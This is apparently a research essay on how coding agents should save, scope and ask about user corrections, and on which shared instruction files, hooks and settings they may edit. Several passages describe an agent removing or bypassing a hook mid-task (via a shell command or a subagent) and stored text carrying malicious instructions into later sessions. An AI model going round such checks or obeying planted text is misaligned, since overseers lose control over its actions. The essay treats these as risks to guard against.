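Liang and colleagues also argue mathematically that agents need both corrections and questions. If a user's preferences change *K* times, an agent that updates its notes after the first error following each change makes at most about *K* errors from outdated notes, however many tasks it does. Without corrections, these errors keep growing with the number of tasks. Questions reduce errors that come from not knowing the preference in the first place. If each question has *m* equally informative answers, *n* questions cut the chance of this kind of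 error to at most 1/*mⁿ*, so one question with three such answers could cut it to a third.

When a user first complains about debug files, the agent can prevent a bad rule by asking how broadly the complaint applies, but the answer shouldn't make the rule permanent. If the user later asks, "Why did you delete my log?", the agent should treat that as new evidence about the rule, even though the user approved it.

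### When to ask during a task

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly the value of an answer declines. They removed information from 84 task descriptions and supplied it at points from 10% to 90% of the way through the work. They ran up to four models on each task, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

On one benchmark, agents that learned the missing goal 10% of the way through solved 78% of tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. Agents with the full description from the start solved 80%, and those that never learned the goal solved 40%. Agents that learned it at the 30% mark solved only 50%, and by the 70% mark learning it made no difference. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway.

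Of the kinds of missing information, a constraint (an unstated rule or limit) is most like a user's correction. On a benchmark of programming tasks, agents succeeded 81% of the time when they learned the constraint 10% of the way through, 68% when they learned it 90% of the way through, and 56% when they never learned it. So a late correction can still help with the current task, though an early one is better.

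*SWE-Clar* (2026) also supports settling requirements early. It compared coding agents that asked all their questions before coding with agents that could keep asking while coding. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the agent asked everything first, and seven succeeded only when it could keep asking. With the other model, the counts were 29 and three. The paper suggests that agents should update their plans and checks whenever a later answer changes an assumption.

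These results apply to questions about the current task. Asking whether to save a correction is different because the answer has no effect until the next task. If the user writes "Clean them before stopping" and the agent can't tell which files "them" refers to, it should ask before deleting anything. It can finish the work before asking whether the instruction also applies to future sessions.

That flexibility is useful because interruptions burden users beyond the time it takes to reply. Horvitz recorded how long people looked at an email before they opened the calendar themselves, and found that they took longer with longer messages. LookOut used this to delay its offers of help until the user had probably finished reading. If someone ignored an offer, the program withdrew it after a while, waiting longer when it estimated a higher probability that the user wanted help.

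A user who has just typed a correction is already paying attention to the agent, so a brief question in the next reply will probably interrupt them very little. The same question an hour later, when the user has moved on to other work, could break their concentration for several minutes. But the agent should keep working while it waits for the answer. If the user types the correction and goes to lunch, they will want to come back to finished work with the question at the end.

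### Agents do not yet ask at the right times

Current models seem to differ widely in how often they ask. Gulati and colleagues ran three models for 100 sessions each and let them decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%, much too late for a question about the goal. Newer models may behave differently, but a harness designer can't assume that a model will ask at a sensible rate by default.

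Telling a model to ask more is not enough. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents that decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, which writes several versions of a program and asks about the differences between them, asks many unnecessary ones. CONTRA's method selects questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. On a benchmark of unclear coding requests, it had the best balance between missed and unnecessary questions with all four models tested. The same test would work for corrections. If the agent would store the same rule whatever the user replied, it has no reason to ask.

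How often an agent asks is also a poor measure of its judgement. *CLEAT* (2026) compared ways of teaching agents when to ask and found that methods that asked about vague requests at similar rates could differ substantially in how well they distinguished those requests from clear ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that extra questions about software tasks can waste users' effort without improving the result, partly because the answers fill the context with irrelevant material. It recommends considering whether the user can answer. A user may know that they dislike leftover files but not whether the rule belongs in auto memory or CLAUDE.local.md, so the agent should ask where the behaviour should apply and choose the file itself when it is free to do so.

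Most of these experiments used simulated users, who reply at once and never lose their train of thought. Such experiments give good evidence about the value of an answer but very little about *k*, the burden of getting it from a real person.

### What users think of silent saving

Assistants already save most memories without asking. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from people who had donated their conversation records. Only 4% followed a message with words such as "remember" or "store". ChatGPT saved the rest unprompted, though a search for such words will miss some less direct requests. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly found that 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates followed a direct command.

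Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had said, but even an accurate record of a passing request can become an unwanted rule. More than half of the memories also contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure, and many people would probably want the agent to ask before saving that.

Interviews suggest that people want more say over what goes into memory, but they disagree about how much. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports on interviews in China, mostly with young students. One participant wanted a warning icon that would show each update and ask whether to accept it. Another wanted to know which old memory a new one had replaced, and a third wanted no memory at all. One person had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

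One interview participant also ran into an unwanted rule while programming. They said the model kept changing the code to fit their first requirement, and they had to start again in a completely new environment to escape it. A notice when the model stored that requirement might have saved them the trouble, if they had read it. The researchers warn that more control means more effort, and that people can tire of making privacy decisions.

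### Ways of asking

An agent can get a user's approval in several ways:

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A question in the next reply | Unclear scope, while the correction is fresh | A "yes" doesn't confirm the exact wording |
| A proposed edit to a file | Rules that will last a long time or affect others | Takes longer to read |
| A batch at the end of the work | Several minor corrections | The user may have left |
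| Saving with a notice and an undo | Private, low-risk notes | The rule stays if the user misses the notice |

Asking a question is quickest, but the user approves only an idea, and the rule the agent then writes can be wrong, as some of TellOnce's rules were. For example, a user who answers "yes" to "Should I always clean up?" hasn't agreed to "delete all log files". A proposed edit shows the exact words and the file they will go into, so the user can catch the mistake. This justifies the extra reading for a shared instruction file, and for a hook, which can block work when it is wrong.

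Batching questions saves time because the user switches attention only once. If each question takes 0.3 minutes for switching attention and 0.2 for reading and answering, three separate questions take 1.5 minutes, while a batch of three takes 0.9. But users may approve a long list out of habit, so the agent should drop proposals that aren't worth a question. It should also record the user's original words during the session, because compaction may remove them before the session ends.

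It can be hard for an agent to tell when the work is over, because it doesn't know which of its replies the user will read last. It could keep unanswered proposals in a list of pending rules that later sessions don't follow, and raise each one again only if the user repeats that complaint. This would suit the instructions that TellOnce defers.

Saving a rule and then notifying the user takes the least effort when the agent is right. Claude Code does this with its "Saved 2 memories" message, but the user has to open the memories to see what they contain. A better notice would include the rule and a way to undo the save: "Saved for this project: delete my own debug files before finishing. Undo?"

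How well saving with a notice works depends on whether users read the notices. Suppose reading one takes three seconds and users immediately undo four out of five unwanted rules. For the easily undone note in the worked example, saving with a notice is better than asking at every value of *p*, and better than merely acknowledging once *p* exceeds about 0.09. For the rule that wastes 15 minutes, it is better than asking only when *p* exceeds about 0.85. If nobody reads the notices, the agent might as well save silently. The four-out-of-five figure is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how many unwanted coding rules people catch this way.

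When an agent can't ask or gets no answer, it can follow Horvitz's advice to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user finish. An agent that is unsure where the debug-file rule applies can save it for the current project only and tell the user, who can then widen it with a two-word reply.

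## Which files may the agent change on its own?

An agent can know exactly what a user wants and still lack the authority to do it. Suppose a developer who joined a team last week writes, "From now on, nobody's agent should leave debug files in this project." The request is clear, but the rule would go into a CLAUDE.md that thirty people share, and a newcomer probably can't decide that for them. Conversely, an agent may be free to write a private note about the user's taste but have little idea whether the user wants one.

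The probability *p* in the model for deciding whether to ask covers only what the user wants, not whether the user is allowed to make the change or has left it to the agent. A third complaint about debug files raises *p*, but it doesn't give the user any more authority over colleagues' agents.

### Who has to live with the change

The table compares five places in Claude Code where a correction could end up. The last column is a proposal.

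| Store | Who is affected | How people find out | How to undo it | Proposed default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private note in auto memory | The user, in one project on one machine | A "Saved" message, or `/memory` | Delete the note | Save it and tell the user |
| Personal instruction file | The user, in every project on the machine | The user opens the file or lists what loaded with `/context` | Delete the line | Show the exact line first, unless the user dictated it |
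| Shared project file | Everyone on the project, after a merge | Version control and code review | Revert the change, after which colleagues must update their copies | Draft it for the team's usual reviewers |
| Hook | A user, team or organisation, depending on the settings file | `/hooks`, or the hook blocks something | Remove it from the settings, though anything it did remains | Show the script and the setting, and wait for approval |
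| Managed settings | Everyone whose machine the organisation manages | Administrators announce it, or users notice its effects | An administrator removes it | Never edit them, but offer to draft a request |

An edit to a project file on the user's disk affects only that user's sessions until somebody commits and merges it, so an agent can draft a rule there without affecting the rest of the team. But it should commit the rule separately. If the rule is part of a change called "Fix login page", a reviewer may check the login code and miss the new rule.

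The edit can also affect more people than the user expects. In some projects, CLAUDE.md is only a link to AGENTS.md, the file Codex reads. Anthropic says that Claude's editing tools block writes through such a link and direct Claude to edit AGENTS.md instead. A correction the user meant for Claude would then affect colleagues who use Codex.

Hooks need extra caution because they can loosen restrictions as well as impose them. Anthropic documents a hook that answers permission prompts on the user's behalf, and warns that with an empty filter it would approve every prompt, including those for file writes and shell commands. A single setting, `disableAllHooks`, turns off every hook except those in managed settings. Claude Code normally picks up hook changes while it is running, so an agent that can freely edit its settings could remove a check in the middle of a task. It could do so without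 bad intentions, for example if the debug-file hook kept sending it back because of a log the user had requested and it concluded that the hook was broken.

The user has no authority over managed settings, so they can't authorize the agent to change them. Anthropic lets developers exclude any CLAUDE.md file from their sessions except the managed one, although a session started with all CLAUDE.md files turned off omits that too. If a managed rule causes the behaviour that annoys the user, the agent can explain this and write a message to the administrator.

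### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote mainly for Claude to read, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. Anthropic says it plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026 and introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Neither company's guidance lists the files an agent may edit after a correction, so the applications below are inferences.

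Anthropic asks Claude to keep to what people have requested and authorised. An agent told only to fix the login page therefore shouldn't also rewrite the team's instructions. A correction such as "Clean them before stopping" is less clear, because it is itself a request and may well ask for something lasting. But it concerns how the agent behaves for this user, and it doesn't authorise a change to anyone else's agent.

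OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in details a user leaves out while carefully controlling the side effects of their actions. Users usually don't specify where to store a correction. This suggests that the agent may choose the place itself, and should choose one that makes the change for the user while affecting as few other people as possible.

OpenAI (2025) named controlling side effects as one way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version moved this principle from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, where they can override it explicitly. He regrets the change, though he also reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference. A user may now tell an agent to edit their own files freely, but that doesn't mean one user can waive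 the protection for everyone else on the team. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists care among those values and describes it as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want agents to ask for approval selectively. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, Anthropic encourages Claude to keep working and to make its choices clear and reversible. It wants Claude to be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives OpenAI's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Creating a hook is more like the changed bank details than the routine bill, because the user gave general permission to fix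 things without this case in mind.

The two documents come closest to discussing stored corrections in their passages on memory. Anthropic wants any memories or instructions that Claude writes for itself to be clear, with relevant approvals easy to verify. It also doesn't want Claude to influence the instructions of AI models, including its own, in ways that the people Claude works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI says a model should not store a request made in one context as a fixed preference unless the user says so. The model should also separate what the user said from what it inferred, and must not claim to have saved or deleted something unless it knows that it did.

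The proposed threshold for saving silently lets an agent rely on strong circumstantial evidence, and OpenAI's standard seems stricter. "You left debug files again" is a borderline case, because it suggests the user wants a lasting change but doesn't tell the agent to remember it. An agent that follows the Spec closely would probably ask, or at least disclose its assumption.

A private note could meet both companies' requirements in a few lines:

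The user said, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." The agent inferred that this instruction applies to this project, and only to files the agent created. The user has seen the notice but has not yet given approval.

In a shared CLAUDE.md, an HTML comment could record who approved a rule. Anthropic says Claude Code removes such comments before loading the file, so the record takes up no context, but people can still read it.

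Both companies admit that models don't always behave as these documents describe, so a team that needs its shared files protected should also limit what the agent is able to edit.

### Whose words count as a correction?

Permission is simplest to establish when the user has explicitly asked for the change, at least for private notes and personal files. For a shared file, whether the user's request is enough depends on their role, which the agent seldom knows. The agent doesn't need to know it if the proposed rule goes through the team's normal review, where the people with authority decide.

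A colleague's review comment is a harder case. If a reviewer writes "Please remove this debug script" on a change the agent prepared, the agent should remove it, because the user almost certainly wants that, but this doesn't settle whether the comment should become a rule. Anthropic advises people to add to CLAUDE.md when a code review catches something Claude should have known about the project, which leaves the decision with a person.

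A reviewer who leads the project may have more authority than the user over the project's standards, but has none over how the user's agent behaves in the user's private work. The reviewer's comment is therefore a good reason to propose a line in the project's file but a weak reason to propose one in the user's personal file. A stranger's comment on an open-source project doesn't justify proposing either unless the user or someone responsible for the project endorses it.

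GitHub builds part of this distinction into Copilot. Copilot uses a repository's memories only in tasks started by people with read permission. Creating a memory requires write permission, so a stranger who comments on a public repository can't add one. The limit on creating memories is sensible but loose. On many teams, even people with write permission need a colleague's approval to merge code, but a repository memory can reach as many people as a line in AGENTS.md without that review.

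Text in a file, email or web page isn't a correction, even if it is phrased as one. Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions in such material as information and to let the people it works for decide what to do about them. If the agent reads a blog post that recommends deleting all logs after debugging, it has only learned the writer's opinion. If the user pastes in the same post and adds, "Do this from now on", the agent can treat the advice as the user's request. Instruction files are different because the user or team has chosen to have the harness load them as guidance.

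Stored text can carry a malicious instruction into later sessions, so an agent should know who wrote a supposed correction before saving it. OpenAI describes a Codex setting that keeps any conversation that used web search or certain other external tools out of memory generation. This reduces the risk, but it would also exclude the user's own complaint about debug files if the agent had looked up an error message in the same conversation. Recording the source of each lesson would be more precise, though it relies on the model to identify the source correctly.

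### How products protect these files

Some safeguards protect users from text that other people wrote. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files. If a project's CLAUDE.md imports one from outside the working folder, Claude Code lists that file and asks the user to approve the import, which stays disabled if the user declines. Anthropic says the dialog is there because other people can commit files to a shared project. In ordinary sessions, Claude Code doesn't ask about imports in the user's personal files, which it treats as the user's own work.

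*Workspace trust*, a user's decision to trust a project folder, does a similar job for hooks in a project's settings. Claude Code applies the same rule if a project's settings move the auto memory folder, because otherwise somebody else's project could redirect the user's private notes. Trusting a project is a judgement about where it came from, so a team should still review each hook added later.

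These safeguards do little to stop a user's own agent from writing a bad rule. Anthropic's example of a PreToolUse hook blocks edits to a list of sensitive files, and a user could add CLAUDE.md and the `.claude` folder to that list. But a hook that covers only the editing tools will miss a change made through a shell command. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec forbids models to get around a prohibition by delegation or indirect action, which would rule out using a shell command or asking a subagent to make the edit. A permission rule that denies the action is a firmer barrier, and it holds even if a hook approves the action.

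Claude Code's ConfigChange event can also trigger a hook that logs or blocks configuration changes during a session. It covers skills and the user, project, local and managed settings, but not CLAUDE.md or auto memory. Anthropic says the event fires when an external process or editor makes a change, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it to catch the agent's own edits.

### Private details in shared files

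A correction can reveal more than the user intends to share. "Stop putting meetings on Thursday afternoons, that's when I have chemotherapy" contains a useful rule and a medical fact. The reason is worth keeping in a private note, but putting it in a project file would disclose the user's illness to the whole team.

OpenAI's Spec addresses this in general terms. As Cornelißen explains, information that is appropriate in a private reply may be out of place in an email or document. In the Spec's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and a message it drafts to her colleagues must not disclose this. Colleagues also read instruction files, so the same principle should apply to those files, although that is again an inference.

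For shared rules, this conflicts with the earlier advice to store the user's exact words and reason beside a rule. A reasonable compromise is to keep the quotation and any personal reason in the private note and put only the required behaviour in the shared file. Even without the reason, "Do not schedule meetings on Thursday afternoons" may make colleagues wonder why, so the agent should first consider whether their agents need the rule. The agent should take the same care with corrections about colleagues. For example, it can rewrite "Don't copy Tom's tests, they're a mess" as "Put each test in its own file".

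Deleting a private detail from a shared file doesn't fully remove it, because version control keeps the old text and colleagues may have copies. The user should therefore see the exact wording of any change before anyone commits it.

Private stores can leak too. CLAUDE.local.md is private only if version control ignores it, so an agent that creates the file should also add it to `.gitignore`. Codex removes secrets such as passwords from the memories it generates, but its memory files also contain supporting evidence from earlier conversations, and OpenAI tells users to review them before sharing the folder. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until the user or Claude removes them, so a personal remark saved to memory can remain after the transcript is deleted.

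### Is it enough that files are reversible?

The argument for giving agents wide autonomy is that instruction files are short, anyone can reverse a change, and approving each change takes up users' time. This is convincing for private notes, because the person a bad note would affect is the same person who would be interrupted to approve it. A notice with an undo button is usually enough for these notes.

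The case for letting the agent make changes on its own is much weaker for shared files, because the user can usually get the same benefit from a private note, and sharing adds only the effect on colleagues. In the invented figures from the main example in the model for asking, a wanted rule saves a person 4.68 minutes and an unwanted one wastes 15. If 60% of colleagues would want the debug-file rule, sharing it wastes about 3.2 minutes per colleague on average, or 32 minutes in total for ten colleagues. More than 76% of them would have to want the rule for sharing to do more good than harm. The agent has spoken to only one person on the team, so it is badly placed to estimate that percentage.

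Reverting the file also doesn't undo what agents did while the rule was in force. If a colleague's agent follows the new rule and deletes a log that was never in version control, restoring the old CLAUDE.md won't bring the log back. Before anyone reverts the rule, somebody has to connect the missing log to it. The user who prompted the rule might, but the colleague has no reason to suspect that an instruction file changed.

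The case for approval can also be overstated. A line in CLAUDE.md doesn't fully bind people, because agents often fail to follow such lines and a developer can exclude the file from their own sessions. Few people would exclude it over a rule about debug files, though, since they would lose every other rule in it. Approval also doesn't mean that everyone agreed, as one busy reviewer may accept the line on behalf of thirty people. But teams already adopt coding standards and lint rules this way, and their members know where to object.

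Approval also makes little sense when a change affects nobody else. On a project with one developer, the shared file is effectively a personal file until a second person joins. A team can give permission in advance, for example by letting agents add lessons to one file that a named person reviews every Friday. The agent could then record the debug-file rule there without interrupting anyone, and colleagues would know where to look if their logs began to disappear.

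## How could this judgement be tested?

To handle a correction well, an agent has to decide whether to save it, where it applies, which file it may go in and when to ask the user. Later, it has to follow the rule where it applies and drop it when the user withdraws it. None of the experiments described so far covers all of this. TellOnce's 192-instruction test covers what to save and where it applies, but not which file to use or whether the agent later follows the rule. In TellOnce's main experiments, Zhou and colleagues leave agents' questions unanswered during the test phase, so an agent that asks at the right moment gains nothing.

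The test set out here is a proposal, and nobody has run it.

### One correction in five versions

The test would start from a list of behaviours, such as deleting debug files, and present each one in five versions.

| Version | What the agent receives | Best response, besides any fix |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | "Delete the debug files before you finish. I'm showing a client this folder today." | Save nothing |
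| Project-wide | "In this project, always delete your debug files before you finish." | Save a rule for this project |
| Personal | "Whatever we're working on, I want your debug files gone before you finish." | Save a rule for all of this user's projects |
| Ambiguous | "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." | Ask where the rule applies |
| Someone else's text | A web page the agent opens contains "Always delete debug files before finishing." | Save nothing |

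Because the behaviour stays the same, an agent can't do well by learning that some topics are usually worth saving. Zhou and colleagues matched their 192 instructions in a similar way, but the wording always revealed the answer. In half of the proposed sets, the user's message should therefore be identical in every version that comes from the user, and the evidence should appear outside that message. For example, the user might have made the same complaint in another project last week, or mentioned a client demo ten messages earlier.

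Saving a rule this harmless for the project and notifying the user would also be a reasonable response to the ambiguous version. So among ambiguous cases, only those where the wrong scope does real harm should count towards the score.

Several people should label each case independently. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply a person's stored preferences only in suitable messages. For example, a preference for jokes should not affect a letter to a tax official. The benchmark excluded cases on which people's judgements might vary. The proposed test should keep some of these, because when the labellers disagree about where a rule applies, the agent should probably ask the user.

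### Later tasks

Each correction would lead to new sessions of four kinds. For the project-wide version, they could be:

- *The rule applies.* The user reports another bug in the same project.
- *The rule does not apply.* The user reports a bug in a different project, whose team keeps all debugging output.
- *An exception applies.* The user asks for an error log and wants to keep it.
- *The user has retracted the rule.* The user has said, "Stop deleting the debug files, I need them now," and then reports another bug.

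Each later task should start from its own copy of the agent's memory and files, so that nothing the agent learns in one task carries over to the next. In their test of assistants, Li and colleagues save the assistant's state at a chosen moment, start every test session from that state without the earlier conversation, and discard any changes the session makes.

They also use two reference agents that would be valuable here, one with no memory and one that receives the right answer. If an agent breaks the debug-file rule even when the researchers put the correct rule in its context, it has trouble following the rule. If it fails only when it relies on its own memory, it has trouble saving or retrieving the rule.

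Some retractions should be indirect. In the debug-file example, the user might mention that the support team now needs every log, without referring to the rule. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has 400 scenarios in which new information makes an old memory invalid. It tests whether a model detects the change, rejects a question that assumes the old state, and acts on the new state. The best model got 55.2% right overall.

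### Seven scores

| Score | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated violations | Work that breaks a rule the user wanted | Later tasks where the rule applies |
| Over-application | Work that follows a correction where the user did not mean it to apply | Later tasks outside its scope or within an exception |
| Needless questions | Questions the agent could have answered itself | Corrections with a clear meaning |
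| Missed questions | Saving or dropping a correction without asking | Ambiguous corrections |
| Wrong store or scope | Rules that reach the wrong tasks or people | Lasting corrections that the agent saved |
| Unapproved changes | Edits to shared files, hooks or settings that nobody authorised | All corrections |
| Failure to forget | Work that still follows a retracted rule | Retracted rules that the agent had followed before |

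The last score leaves out rules the agent never followed, since otherwise an agent that learned nothing would score perfectly on forgetting. Some agents also tidy up without any rule. A good control would be an agent that never received the correction, which would show how many deletions happen without it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark with 1,742 questions about explicit requests to forget, also scores its results against paired control versions.

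A test should measure what agents ask as well as how often they ask, because they often ask the wrong questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, makes this easier to score by separating details the agent could find in the user's history from those only the user knows. By default, even the best agent asked for just 44.3% of the details that only the user knew. Adding a step for clarifying questions raised that share and the success rate, but also the proportion of questions that were unnecessary.

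### Why one score is not enough

Suppose the test covers ten behaviours, each in all five versions, for 50 corrections in total. Each of the 20 project-wide and personal corrections has one later task where the rule applies. Another 30 later tasks check whether the agent applies a rule where it shouldn't: one for each one-off correction, one for each piece of outside text, and one in a different project for each project-wide rule.

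In this simplified example, agents always follow the rules they have saved and never comply by luck, and users answer every question correctly. The first agent saves every correction in a file that covers all projects. The last agent is invented to show what fairly good judgement might look like.

| Agent | Repeated violations | Over-application | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
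| Saves everything | 0 of 20 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Saves nothing | 20 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Asks every time | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Uses judgement | 4 of 20 | 3 of 30 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 10 |

Adding up the later tasks each agent got right would be misleading, because the total depends on the mix of tasks. In this test, a rule applies in 20 of the 50 tasks and none applies in the other 30, so the agent that saves everything gets 20 right and the agent that saves nothing gets 30. If a rule applied in 40 tasks and none applied in 10, the agent that saves everything would win by 40 to 10.

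Yoon and colleagues report a better summary. They take the share of suitable cases where a model applies a preference and subtract the share of unsuitable cases where it does. Both extreme agents score zero, whatever the mix of tasks, while the agent with judgement scores 80 − 10 = 70 points. The agent that asks every time scores 100, so the question scores should still be reported alongside this measure.

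Real models can come close to the extremes. In Yoon and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7% of the suitable preferences and 86.5% of the unsuitable ones, while GPT-5.2 applied 87.3% and 41.0% respectively. When Gemini was told to use preferences only where appropriate, it applied just 12.8% of the unsuitable ones, and its rate for suitable ones fell by less than four points. These models are no longer current, but the result suggests that an agent can avoid unwanted personalisation without losing much of the useful kind.

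Agents that remember nothing have an advantage on a test that measures only over-application. In *OP-Bench*, adding a memory system lowered scores by 26% to 61%, and more sophisticated systems tended to do worse.

### How many cases are enough?

TellOnce made no unwanted rules in the 72 cases where it should not have saved one. If the true error rate is *r* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

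*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 72, this gives 4.1%. A simple approximation is 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without an error, or about 470 with one error. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

Even the 4.1% is optimistic, because the 72 cases are 24 behaviours, each phrased in three ways, and so are not independent. If a model that mishandles one phrasing tends to mishandle the others, the evidence is closer to 24 independent cases, and the true rate could be as high as 11.7%. To look for rare errors, the proposed test should therefore use about 300 different behaviours rather than 300 versions of a few. Running the same case ten times doesn't solve the problem either, since it mostly measures how consistent the model is on that case.

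Measuring common errors takes far fewer cases than measuring rare ones. If an agent breaks 45% of the rules it should follow, 100 independent cases are enough to estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points. Testers could sensibly use most of their cases to check for unapproved changes, which should be rare and can affect a whole team.

### Can a model play the user?

Running thousands of sessions with real people would be slow and expensive, so most researchers have a language model play the user. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated users with five real researchers at 790 points and found that the simulation reproduced the timing of corrections better than their content.

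It scored an F1 of 0.906 out of 1 for timing (a combined measure of missed and unwarranted corrections), and it stayed silent at 94.0% of the points where the researcher had. But in the cases where the researcher had made a correction, its own correction expressed the exact preference only 66.8% of the time.

The good result for timing depends partly on how often users make corrections, which they did at 45% of the points in this study. If they did so at only 10%, the same simulation would produce many more false complaints, and about 36% of its corrections would come when the real user would have said nothing.

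The weaker result for content matters more here because an agent that learns a lesson perfectly will still fail the later task if the simulated user complained about the wrong thing. The proposed test should therefore use fixed, human-written corrections, with the simulated user only answering questions and reacting to the agent's work.

The simulated users' answers need checking too. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of these answers added details that were absent from the task, and 9% contradicted it. An agent could seem good at asking questions simply because the simulated user volunteers so much.

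Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played airline and retail customers in 165 tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to real users, people scored 92.7 and the best model scored 76.0. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and tended to change course quietly instead of objecting to an agent's mistake. Testing with such users would make unwanted rules look less troublesome than they are.

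The most relevant check is in *SWE-WhatIf*. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) turned 89 recorded coding sessions into tasks for new agents, with a simulated user based on what the real user wanted and why. They told one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. If the simulated user is good, the second agent should look better because it needs less correction to complete the work.

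With Kim and colleagues' simulation, the agent that avoided those actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would be chance. None of the three rival simulations distinguished the agents significantly better than chance. Even the best simulation is therefore fairly insensitive to repeated mistakes. Anyone running the proposed test should first try this check on their own simulated users, and should judge violations from the files the agent leaves rather than from whether the simulated user complains.

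### What recorded sessions can add

Recordings of real work show how people phrase corrections. The largest collection here with labelled corrections is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects. A model labels the user's messages as corrections, rejections, failure reports or none of these. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in one of these ways after about 46% of prompts, while the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

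SWE-chat could supply realistic wording for the test, but its labels don't show whether a user meant a correction to last. Its sessions come from developers who chose to publish them, and about 16% are from a single project. If a user abandons an agent's work completely, the session never reaches the collection, so some of the worst failures are missing.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes of visible disagreement in 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat's first release. In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. A session with any such episode was followed by another in the same project 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one.

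A difficult project or a demanding user would produce the same pattern as an agent that forgets what users tell it. Tang and colleagues also can't see the mistakes that developers fix silently. SWE-chat partly solves this by recording which lines the agent wrote and which of them the user later changed or deleted.

Recordings can also be the starting point for a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes the beginnings of 100 SWE-chat sessions and continues them to see whether an agent does more than it should. It uses at most four sessions from any project, because a random sample would contain about 31 from a single project. The same method would work for the score for unapproved changes if the researchers stopped each recording just after a real correction.

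*AgentLogs* (2026) links 635,886 sessions on GitHub to their pull requests, so it could show what agents do with colleagues' review comments, though nearly all its sessions come from Copilot's cloud agent. Another collection, TraceLab, can't be used to study corrections because, according to *AgentLogs*, its prompts were removed before release.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns recorded sessions into 109 repeatable tasks and counts how much correction each agent needs. It could use fewer than 1% of the original 11,260 sessions, mainly because each task needs a recoverable version of the project and an outcome that a computer can check. It measures corrections only within a single task, so a separate memory test has to check whether the agent applies the lesson in the next one.

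Benchmarks with several sessions do follow it, but they leave out other parts of the problem. Agents that score almost perfectly on tests of recall do poorly on the linked tasks in *MemoryArena* (2026), which supports scoring an agent's work rather than its recall. But *MemoryArena* does not test whether an agent may edit a team's files. Li and colleagues' benchmark covers changing preferences and the boundary between work and personal life, but its users never say which setting they want, so it can't show how an agent handles an explicit "from now on".

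### What only a field trial can show

A field trial would measure what the proposed test has to assume: how much a question bothers people, whether they read notices, and how long an unwanted rule stays in place before somebody removes it.

*MemoSync* (2026) shows how such a study might begin. It describes a system in which developers review the scope of each memory, and compares it with automatic memory and with instruction files that developers maintain themselves. In the main study, 132 participants each worked on two projects over four sessions. Nine developers also used the system on their own projects for a week, which is long enough to learn whether developers find the questions annoying but probably too short for many rules to go out of date.

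Real users also make comparisons that a simulated user might not. In the human study for *MultiSessionCollab*, participants noticed that the agent's learned preferences helped, but less than repeating a preference in the session. They also introduced preferences that the researchers had not assigned.

A longer trial could randomly assign developers to an agent that asks before saving a rule or one that saves it and notifies them. Where people share instruction files, the trial should assign whole teams, because one person's rule can change a colleague's results. The researchers would count repeated corrections and the rules people undo, and measure the time people spend answering the agent's questions.

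After a month, researchers could show each developer a sample of that developer's own corrections and ask which ones they had wanted to last. The sample should include corrections the agent did not save, because asking only about the saved ones would reveal unwanted rules but miss the ones the agent should have kept.

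## How could this judgement be trained?

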